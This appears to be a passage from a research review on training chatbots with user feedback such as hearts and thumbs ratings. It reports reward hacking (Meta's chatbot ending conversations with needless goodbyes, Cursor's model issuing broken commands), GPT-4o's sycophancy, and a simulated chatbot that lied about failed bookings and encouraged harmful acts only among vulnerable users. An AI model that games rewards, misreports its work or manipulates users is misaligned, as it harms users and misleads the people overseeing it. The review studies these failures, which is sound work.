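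The trial also doesn't establish how much the advice helped. Of those who received it, 75.6% said at follow-up that they had followed it. In the hobby group, 59.5% also reported following the chatbot's advice, because GPT-4o gave recommendations there too. The hobby chat was therefore an active control, and everyone had a chat, so we can't tell whether talking to GPT-4o was better than nothing. We also can't tell how much of the early difference came from advice lowering people's mood and how much came from hobby talk raising it. Luettgau and colleagues think the hobby chats gave people a temporary lift.

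All the outcomes were self-reported, including whether people had followed the advice. Averages can hide harm to a minority, so the researchers checked how many people had become clearly more depressed or anxious by follow-up. The share was about 6–8% in each condition, with no sign that personal advice raised the risk.

In the personal advice group, people who said they had followed the advice improved more by follow-up than those who hadn't, by 0.11. This doesn't show that following the advice helped them, because the gap was larger in the hobby group (0.17), and in both groups part of it was already there straight after the chat, before anyone had had time to act (0.05 for personal advice and 0.13 for hobbies). People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to feel better and to act. Others may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In an exploratory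 analysis, people were also more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that had flattered them, so following advice is weak evidence that the advice was good.

Comparing the three instructions is more relevant to training, because they changed the model's replies while participants kept to the subject they had chosen. Telling the model to stress safety or specific actions made no clear difference to well-being. But when the model was given the participant's details, well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher than without them (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08).

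Mood at the end of the chat would probably have favoured the personalised version too. At that point, personalised advice trailed hobby talk by 0.07 and advice as a whole trailed it by 0.09, which implies that advice without personal details trailed by about 0.11. By this rough calculation, personalisation led by 0.04 early and 0.05 later. So in the same trial, the early difference between hobby talk and advice nearly vanished, while the difference between personalised and other advice seems to have lasted. These effects are tiny, and even the personalised versions did no better than hobby talk in the end.

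Perhaps most single conversations have little lasting effect for a report to predict. *Efficacy of an Unguided, Digital Single-Session Intervention for Internalizing Symptoms* compared 409 online workers who were offered a one-session digital programme with 419 on a waiting list. The groups did not differ significantly in depression, anxiety or well-being after two or eight weeks. The programme wasn't a chatbot, and some replies may matter even if the average effect is small. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, more than 60% of people followed even the highest-stakes advice, so a very good or very bad recommendation could change someone's life. Such cases would be hard to detect in average well-being, and reports at the end of a conversation may not reveal them either.

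### Warmer models over a month

Small effects might add up over repeated conversations. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by varying how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. Adding the vector made Meta's Llama 3.1 more "relationship-seeking", meaning that it joked, displayed emotion, claimed to have its own experiences and showed more interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cooler and more formal.

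In the main trial, researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five strengths of the vector, including zero. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, half of them about emotional and personal matters and half about UK policy. Most ratings used scales from 0 to 100. The emotional health measure combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being, and the social health measure covered loneliness and contact with other people.

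| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful, average over the month | No clear difference (0.2 points higher) |
| Mood after emotional conversations | 2.5 points higher |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | 6 points higher |
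| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | 0.04 standard deviations higher (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The researchers assigned the versions at random, so this is a comparison of responses. The warmer versions got better ratings and left people in a better mood, but a month of using them had no measurable effect on emotional health. The interval is narrow enough to rule out an average benefit or harm of more than about 0.1 points on the 0–10 distress scale used earlier.

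The early ratings did not even predict well what people would like later. Over time, people liked the warm versions less and the cool ones more, so the warm versions' advantage was nearly three times as large in the first session as in the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically collect preferences from single interactions, when relationship-seeking is most appealing.

The wording of the question seems to matter, since "helpful" was a better guide to later emotional health than "likeable" in two comparisons. Users rated the warm and cool versions equally helpful, and their emotional health at the end was also equal. At first, people liked the chatbot 3.9 points more after emotional conversations than after political ones. Over the month, though, they rated the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful and ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06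 standard deviations).

That isn't enough to build a reward on, because it rests on two comparisons from one trial, and people discussing housing policy were not judging the same kind of help as people discussing their marriages. It is also hard to reconcile with the earlier argument for asking users how distressed they are now instead of whether the chatbot helped. Participants who used the warm versions reported better mood at the time, but their health was no better a month later.

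The warm versions did have another lasting effect, making participants 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who grew sadder each week when the chats ended, even as they liked the chatbot less. About 23% of participants did, and the researchers estimated one extra case for every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Missing a chatbot is not an illness, and some of the sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Still, a developer would not learn about this pattern from ratings of how pleasant each chat was.

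Like the other trials, this one did not randomly assign anyone to go without a chatbot for the month. A separate group of 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered questions about their health a month later. Warmth made no detectable difference to their health either.

### Personalised advice over five days

People can also react negatively at first to a style they later accept. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version without personal information, one that remembered earlier sessions, or one that had a summary of a long survey the person had filled in beforehand.

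After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised version, by 0.35 standard deviations for the one with memory and 0.41 for the one with the survey. The memory version had no earlier sessions to draw on yet, so its instructions to personalise may have been enough to put people off. The gap for the survey version then shrank by about 0.05 standard deviations per session, so roughly half of it was gone by the fifth day. A developer who tested the versions for only one day would have overestimated how much people minded the personalisation.

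The trial also measured how comfortable people felt seeking advice from other humans. By the end, those with the survey version were more comfortable asking an expert than those without personalisation, by 0.29 standard deviations. In the other two groups, comfort with asking acquaintances, friends and experts had fallen since the start. Yet people rated the three versions similarly for competence and for how close they felt to them, so those ratings did not reflect the versions' different effects on comfort with seeking advice elsewhere.

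Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on survey data feels more like a machine, and therefore less like a replacement for a human adviser. This explanation is speculative. The difference is one of many results, and the researchers measured it right after the last session, so it may not have lasted either.

### Thumbs-up and regret

Trials of this kind exclude or protect people in serious trouble and last a few weeks at most, but records of ordinary use include rarer and more serious cases. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched conversations with Anthropic's Claude for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really hers, or act against her values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's theory that her neighbours are spying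 on her, calling her partner "toxic", and writing her break-up message word for word.

Severe cases are rare. Anthropic reported severe potential for false beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. A language model classified the conversations, after the researchers had checked it against human labels.

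Sharma and colleagues ran the same classification on 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of these interactions overall, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe potential in all three categories. In cases where the text suggested that the potential had become real, the share was well below the baseline when users seemed to have adopted value judgements or taken actions that weren't their own, but above it when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

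The ratings for false beliefs are the most worrying for anyone who wants to train on reports. These users thanked Claude and wrote things like "you've opened my eyes". Some later ended relationships or lost money, and most kept their false beliefs. Someone who has been misled and doesn't know it will sincerely report that the conversation helped. She might give the same answer a month later, so a delayed self-report could fail for the same reason.

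The low ratings for regretted actions show that users who regret following Claude give it bad ratings, but not that users in general do so once they have acted. The classifier's instructions required users to link both the action and their regret to the AI, so the conversations it counted were bound to include many unhappy users, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. People who sent a message written by Claude and were pleased with the outcome would not have counted.

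The high ratings for conversations with disempowerment potential should also be read with some caution. Both the share of thumbs-up ratings and the share of interactions with disempowerment potential rose during the period. From July to October 2025, about 83% of all ratings were positive. A type of conversation that occurred only in those months would have beaten the overall baseline by about 3 points even if users liked it no more than anything else. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, but they describe no adjustment for the month. Users who rate conversations are also a self-selected minority. We don't know how the same users would have rated a different reply, so the ratings are evidence about kinds of conversation, not about which response users would prefer.

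The same researchers did compare responses in another experiment, using a reward model instead of users. They wrote 360 artificial conversations in which a user invites a disempowering reply, for example by asking Claude to confirm a suspicion. They generated 32 replies to each and used a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best reply from larger and larger samples. If the reward model favoured disempowering replies, as users apparently did, it should have picked them more often as the samples grew. It sometimes picked a disempowering reply, but the share of such replies hardly changed, so overall the reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged them.

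One published example shows how hard it is to say which reply is better. A user with a report due at five hasn't eaten, can't concentrate and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells her to stop, eat something at once and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to her. The reward model scored the first much higher, though the researchers classify that reply as supporting disempowerment. For a hungry person with a deadline, the first reply may well be better. If she asks the same thing every afternoon for a month and can no longer plan a day without it, the second would probably have served her better, but her thanks on the first afternoon could be the same in both cases.

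## What happens when models are trained on users' reports?

Several companies have trained AI systems on heart reactions, thumbs ratings and follow-up messages, and have published the results. These results bear on the training test of whether reports still identify the better reply once a policy has learned to get good reports. The trained models generally got better reactions, but it is much less clear whether they did users more good.

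### What complaints and praise can teach a model

In the most direct test, Liu and colleagues used a language model to find praise and complaints in chat logs, then trained two small open models, Vicuna and Mistral, to make praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 after training on feedback from WildChat, and to 21.3 after training on feedback from LMSYS, a collection of chats in which people were mostly testing models. Mistral's score rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with the WildChat feedback but hardly improved with the LMSYS feedback. Many of the LMSYS users who gave praise were encouraging a model to break its safety rules, so their praise was a poor guide to quality.

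A complaint can also explain what went wrong. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite criticised responses, either using the complaint or from the original request alone, and trained the small models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, using the complaint raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10. But it lowered the score on WildBench from 28.0 to 23.4, which is worse than with no training. This is possibly because users already state what they want in WildBench requests, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely.

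Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation rather than the feedback. They had language models revise flawed responses with and without the user's complaint. In real conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, compared with 53% and 26% for a small model. The researchers then asked another model which revision was better, without showing it the complaint. Even when only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, this judge preferred it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Language models also scored the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, so those scores may understate how useful complaints are.

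The figures for real conversations are weak evidence, though. A language model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem by checking it against the complaint, which favours the revision written to satisfy that complaint. Its judgments also agreed poorly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers got firmer evidence by planting errors in good responses, so that they knew what needed fixing. Feedback that explained the solution raised the small model's success rate from 43% to 78%, but feedback that only indicated that something was wrong added about 10 percentage points for the small model and 3 for the large one.

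Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models on the feedback and left out praise. They found that only 48% of the real complaints would apply to other people with the same request. The rest reflected personal wishes, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan.

Peng and colleagues had more success by training a reward model on the feedback first. On a hard test of whether reward models can ignore superficial style, theirs chose the right response 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional ones. On another standard test, their model scored below seven of those eight. They then used it to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. The score rose to only 58.6 when they picked the training responses in advance instead of generating new ones as Llama changed.

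The policy also solved 87.9% of school maths problems, up from 83.6%. Flattery doesn't make an answer correct, so the reward model must have learned something about quality. Peng and colleagues had built it on Qwen3, a language model that could already solve such problems, so some of that knowledge may not have come from users.

A few hundred wrong labels had a large effect. Users sometimes complained when a model rightly refused a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected the labels for 572 of these complaints, about 0.3% of the data. A smaller version of their reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90% of the time with the correction and 29% without it. But the correction also made the reward model favor refusals more often on ordinary requests, where it preferred a helpful answer 72% of the time with the correction and 97% without it.

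### Who gives feedback

Peng and colleagues also found that, for datasets of the same size, drawing the data from ten times as many users produced a better reward model. But even a large dataset contains feedback only from people who respond. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that users of the Meta AI chatbot give a "love" reaction, a heart, to about 0.1% of its messages. These reactions are concentrated in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing.

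Training on hearts therefore gives most influence to people who give many of them. Suppose everyone sends the same number of messages, but 5% of users put a heart on 4% of the replies they like, while the other 95% do so for only 0.04%. A new model then pleases the first group more and the second group less.

| | Replies liked, old model | Replies liked, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Users who often give hearts (5%) | 50% | 60% |
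| Everyone else (95%) | 50% | 40% |
| All users | 50% | 41% |
| Share of all replies that get a heart | 0.119% | 0.135% |

Hearts rise by 14% although users like fewer of the replies. A randomised comparison of the two models would also show this rise, because random assignment doesn't make silent users click. A developer could in principle correct for the missing reactions by giving more weight to hearts from people who rarely give them. But to choose the weights, the developer would need to know how often silent users like a reply without reacting, which the logs don't contain.

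The reply can also change how likely people are to react. Someone may give a heart to a friendly goodbye because the end of a chat is a natural time to react, even if she liked the previous message just as much. In the earlier model of clicks, Y = Y\* × T, training can raise the number of clicks by improving users' opinion of the reply (Y\*) or just by prompting them to click (T).

### How Meta trained on hearts

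Han and colleagues first had to choose a signal to train on. Among new users of Meta AI, those whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations across people, so they don't show that responses that get hearts cause users to come back, let alone that they help them.

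They then trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million responses to predict whether a response would get a heart. Hearts are so rare that the researchers raised their share of the training data to 10%. On new conversations, the model scored a response with a heart higher than one without in about 85% of comparisons. But the two responses came from different conversations, so some of this accuracy could come from recognising the kinds of chat in which people give hearts.

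Han and colleagues checked whether training on single labels teaches a reward model to rank responses to the same prompt. They took a public set of response pairs, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if annotators had chosen it and 0 if they had rejected it. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on full pairs. But the random selection made the label unrelated to the prompt, whereas in Meta's logs the prompt helps predict the label because some subjects attract far more hearts than others. The check therefore supports the method in general more than its use on hearts.

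A test on live traffic was more convincing. The researchers took ten candidate chatbots that they had not trained on hearts, had them all answer the same 10,000 prompts, and averaged each one's P[Love] scores. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often real users gave hearts when they tried the chatbots. With only ten chatbots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful. Differences in subject matter couldn't produce the result, because every chatbot answered the same prompts. P[Love] could therefore rank new models by how many hearts they would get.

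Finally, they trained a larger Llama model with three rewards. A reward model trained on paid annotators' choices scored helpfulness, a safety reward model penalised harmful responses, and P[Love] scored responses to prompts from real users. Over about 10,000 training steps, the policy generated four responses to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout, while P[Love] had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers then randomly assigned users to the three resulting versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

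| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | – | 9.7% more | 28% more |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 280 more hearts per million messages. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although many came from the same users.

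Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because only the differences between scores are meaningful. The formula for pairs implies that annotators would prefer the original model's response about 52% of the time with a gap of 0.07 points, and about 56% of the time with a gap of 0.25 points. These conversions are rough because the gaps vary between prompts, but they suggest a small loss with the lower weight and a noticeable but not dramatic one with the higher weight.

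Most of the visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. P[Love] was also a poor guide to whether an answer was factual, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

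Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The one with the higher weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it repeated the goodbye after each further message. In another example, a user greeted it and it replied that it had been nice chatting.

Users often give hearts as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. A heart on a farewell may well be thanks for help given ten messages earlier, but P[Love] learned only that farewells tend to get hearts. When training rewards farewells, the policy learns to produce them without the conversation that led to the heart. Sharma and colleagues note a similar problem with Claude's thumbs, which apply to a whole conversation rather than a single response.

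The goodbyes explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. Even if every extra "bye" message had received twice the usual number of hearts, hearts would have risen by only about 2%. The new tone and the missing questions probably mattered more. In one published example, a user said that their day was going badly. The original model's reply was sympathetic and ended by asking what was on their mind. The version with the higher P[Love] score replaced that question with a reassurance that tough times pass and a list of resources. That question could prompt the woman who argued with her sister to mention her sister.

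P[Love] continued to predict hearts fairly well. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two trained models, and hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The problem was the weak connection between hearts and anything of value, which a better predictor of hearts would not have fixed.

Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high. A weighted sum can let a charming but unhelpful response score well, which a minimum helpfulness score would prevent. The result would then depend on how accurately the paid annotators had judged helpfulness, and they were not the users in the conversations.

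### Why another team at Meta avoided direct training

Nie and colleagues, who developed Meta's character chatbots, decided not to use predicted reactions as rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Delayed feedback: users tend to skip the thumbs up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it when the final answer arrives. The reward model therefore favours long answers over questions.
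- Ending bias: users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the reward model favours flattery.
- Uneven ratios: some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different balance of positive and negative reactions from others, such as image requests. The reward model can predict reactions by recognising the kind of conversation.
- Confounding context: a user who was already happy two messages ago is likely to stay happy, so the reward model pays too much attention to the earlier mood and too little to the latest response.

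Some of these problems do more harm than others. If the reward model gives a bonus for romantic role-play or for a user's earlier good mood, that bonus cancels when the developer compares replies to the same prompt, but the reward model may learn little else. A preference for long answers or farewells doesn't cancel, because the policy can produce more of them.

Nie and colleagues kept two of the signals, the predicted chance of a thumbs up and the predicted chance that the user continues the conversation. They used these as extra scores when ranking candidate responses for rejection sampling, while the main reward came from trained annotators' choices. Picking the best of four responses can at most quadruple a response's probability, which limits the harm from a bad score, but only for one round. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four responses, and the small preferences added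 up over thousands of steps.

Training a policy on annotators' choices can go wrong too. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the twelfth version of the character chatbot above the previous version 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the number of people using the chatbot barely changed, but they used it 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues don't report a clear harm to users, but they now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large disagreement between the two reward models, as a warning.

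The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 agreed with them in 61% of that month's interactive comparisons, but in only 50–51% of comparisons from the next three batches, which is no better than chance. Nie and colleagues attribute this to changes in the conversations. Retraining the model on new data restored much of its accuracy. A reward model that ranks current replies reasonably well can therefore be useless for ranking a later policy's replies.

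Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests, which was success by the team's own standard. The largest increase in how much people used the chatbot was 19.4%. Neither these tests nor the tests of hearts measured whether users were less lonely, slept better or had an easier week.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days after completing the release.

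The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made the shift worse because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI doesn't report testing the same update without the ratings reward, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from it.

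Adding a new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 in all three of Han and colleagues' models, but adding a weight of 0.3 for hearts cut helpfulness's share of the total from 70% to 54%.

An article on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, suggests that sycophancy is likely when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A woman who describes an argument with her sister has a good deal to gain, at least in the short term, from a reply that takes her side, while a paid annotator judging that reply has little to gain from it.

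OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in small randomised comparisons seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before the release. It relied on the users' positive signals and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's comparison tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses and how much people used ChatGPT, so they measured much the same thing as the new reward. Adding more users would not have fixed this. To find out whether the training had gone wrong, OpenAI needed an outcome that agreeable replies couldn't improve so easily, or someone willing to decide against the test results.

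OpenAI promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Willison (2025) quotes the company as admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In August, OpenAI said that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. But long-term satisfaction is still self-reported, and users were often satisfied when Claude had confirmed their false beliefs.

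### Could a model learn to exploit only some users?

GPT-4o's flattery lasted only days, partly because it was easy to see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already studied a less visible danger. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with these users, and then they trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations.

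In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, users who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them. Within just a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them, although the safety-trained model it started from almost never did so.

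Those simulated users rewarded bad replies by design, so it isn't very surprising that the policy learned to give them. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users in the therapy setting reward good advice and a minority reward encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the policy learned to encourage them while treating the rest appropriately.

Such a small group can matter because a policy may reply differently to different people. If v is the share of vulnerable users, the average reward is

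$$v\,R_{\text{vulnerable}}+(1-v)\,R_{\text{others}}$$

If the policy can tell from the conversation which users are vulnerable, it can raise the reward from them without losing any from the others. A small v slows this learning, because examples are rare, but doesn't reverse it. If the policy can't tell which users are vulnerable, encouraging everyone gains reward from 2% of users and loses it from 98%, so training makes this less likely.

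In the simulation, the users' background information plainly described the vulnerable ones as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't depend on this wording. Real users give less consistent clues that they are vulnerable, but a chatbot that remembers past conversations can collect many of them. The study had no real users, and its simulated conversations were only one or two exchanges long.

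Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even when it made up 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on these tests.

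Real deployments have since confirmed part of this prediction. GPT-4o became harmfully agreeable after an update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, although other changes may have contributed. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations highly, which suggests that the incentive in the simulation also exists in real use. However, the reward model they tested didn't favour such replies overall.

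None of these companies has reported a model that learned to single out vulnerable users, but their usual tests would probably have missed one. If training lowered the well-being of 2% of users by half a standard deviation and left everyone else unaffected, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations. A trial would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Companies could instead look at conversations with users who seem dependent or easily led, where Williams and colleagues found the harm.

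### Learning from programmers

Programmers' reactions might seem safer, because code either works or doesn't. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the code editor company Cursor turns users' responses into rewards for its coding model. A summary on daily.dev reports that the company releases a newly trained version every five hours. Users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

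Cursor's model also learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken commands to its tools and by asking unnecessary questions instead of editing the code. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, had come to ask too few questions. Users gave it hearts for farewells, so a question delayed the reward, whereas a question from Cursor's model postponed an edit that the user might reject. A developer who knew only that users' reactions had improved could not have told which of these changes had happened.

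An edit that a programmer keeps is better evidence than a heart, because the programmer has usually had some chance to see whether it works. But the signal covers only the edits the model attempts. Cursor's engineers could spot the broken commands by inspecting the model's output, but it would be harder to notice that a chatbot no longer asks a distressed person what happened.

### Which uses have held up

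Users' reports have held up best as a way to find failures. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI still considered a thumbs down a sign that something had usually gone wrong. Users who complain also often say what the fault was, so a developer can check it before changing anything. If the user was wrong, as with the complaints about justified refusals, the developer spends some time checking but doesn't train the model on the user's mistake. This method misses harms that users don't notice. For example, a user who wrongly believes that the chatbot has booked her flight won't complain until she gets to the airport.

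Predicted reactions can also be used to rank candidate models, as the correlation of 0.95 showed. Han and colleagues propose using P[Love] to block releases that would reduce hearts, alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. This is sensible, because a fall in hearts is a good reason to look for a fault. A rise is a much weaker reason to release a model, since users' approval persuaded OpenAI to release the GPT-4o update.

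The case for giving users' reactions a small weight alongside other rewards is less settled. With a weight of 0.1, Meta's chatbot got more hearts and lost little measured helpfulness, and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes. But less obvious side effects remained. The share of messages containing "bye" nearly tripled, and follow-up questions still fell by about half. There is also no general rule for how small the weight should be, because that depends on how closely users' reactions match how much they benefit, and neither Meta team measured benefit.

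User reactions have worked poorly as a direct or heavily weighted reward. Nie and colleagues rejected predicted reactions as a direct reward for reinforcement learning, and Han and colleagues saw clear reward hacking when they gave heart reactions more weight. OpenAI's use of reactions both to train a model and to approve it also failed, because the approval test missed the same problems as the reward.

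Even the successful cases only showed increases in hearts, thumbs and time spent. Meta's hearts increased most in relationship support, companionship and role-play, where a kinder tone may really comfort people. The extra hearts could mean that more people felt better afterwards, or that about as many did but more gave hearts because the model said a warmer goodbye and asked one fewer question.

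## What would blinded outcome measures add?

A user who gives a chat a heart has just read its goodbye, so the heart can't show whether the chat left them better off or just ended warmly. Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients know which treatment they got, and they deal with it by blinding, which means keeping the people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment.

### Whom researchers can blind

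Suppose a trial randomly assigns users to an old or a new chatbot. Users who know they have the new one may expect more from it, and so feel better or say they do. Users who know they have the old one may drop out or look for help elsewhere. Blinding the participants prevents this, and *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no statistical method can reliably correct for such biases afterwards.

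In a medical trial, a therapist who believes in a new method may be warmer when using it or give patients more time. Blinding those who provide treatment keeps the care equal. Researchers use the term "performance bias" for differences in how the two groups behave or are cared for.

Assessors judge the outcome, for example by rating symptoms or marking a test. If they know who got the new treatment, they may see the improvement they hope for, an error known as detection bias. Patients who rate their own symptoms are their own assessors, so preventing detection bias in their ratings requires blinding them. Analysts decide which participants to exclude and which results to emphasise. If the data are labelled only "group A" and "group B" until the analysis is complete, they can't make these choices in favour of the new treatment.

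### How large is the bias?

*Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials* (Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed trials that randomised whether patients were blinded. In the ideal design, patients receive either a treatment or a control, and some in each group know which they received while others don't. If the treatment looks more effective among the patients who know, the difference must come from their knowledge. Across 12 trials with 3,869 patients, the treatment effect in patients' reports was on average 0.56 standard deviations larger among those who knew (95% interval 0.41 to 0.71). That would be 1.1 points on the 0–10 distress scale used earlier.

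Only two of the trials had all four groups. The other ten compared acupuncture, a sham that patients believed was another real treatment, and no acupuncture. The same acupuncture patients served in both comparisons, so their results cancel:

$$(\text{acupuncture}-\text{nothing})-(\text{acupuncture}-\text{sham})=\text{sham}-\text{nothing}$$

The excess in these trials is therefore the difference between a convincing sham and no treatment. It includes both biased reporting and any real relief from the sham, which would count as benefit (B). It averaged 0.63 in the acupuncture trials. In the two other trials, which tested distant healing for chronic fatigue and echinacea for colds, it averaged 0.17, with a margin of error that included zero.

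Outcomes that didn't depend on patients' reports showed no such excess. In one trial, blinded observers timed 560 arthritis patients on a standard test of getting up and walking, and the patients' knowledge made a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. But knowledge did seem to change behaviour. In the longer trials, 7% of control patients who knew they were controls dropped out, compared with 4% of those who didn't know, and those who knew also used other treatments more. In a chatbot trial, people who know they are in the waiting group might similarly use a different chatbot.

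*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as the MetaBLIND study, found a very different result. It compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments, using 142 meta-analyses with 1,153 trials. It measured bias as a ratio of odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that treatments looked better in unblinded trials. For blinding patients who reported their own outcomes, the ratio was 0.91 (95% interval 0.61 to 1.34). Multiplying the ratio's logarithm by √3/π, about 0.55, converts it roughly to standard deviations. On that scale, unblinded trials exaggerated effects by 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from an exaggeration of 0.27 to an understatement of 0.16.

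MetaBLIND also found no average effect of blinding providers or assessors. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, another synthesis, estimated a ratio of 0.90 for blinding patients and providers together on yes-or-no outcomes, with an interval that included 1, the value for no effect.

The intervals of the two main studies, 0.41 to 0.71 and −0.16 to 0.27, don't overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. MetaBLIND may have missed a real bias. It compared separate trials, which can differ in more than blinding. For example, unblinded trials may have accepted a wider range of patients and supervised treatment less closely. Both would make the treatment look less effective and could hide the bias. Some patients in "blinded" trials had probably also worked out which treatment they were getting. The estimate for patients' reports is imprecise too, because only 33 of the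 132 trials behind it had blinded the patients. When Moustgaard and colleagues left out trials with unclear blinding, the estimate moved from 0.91 to 1.10.

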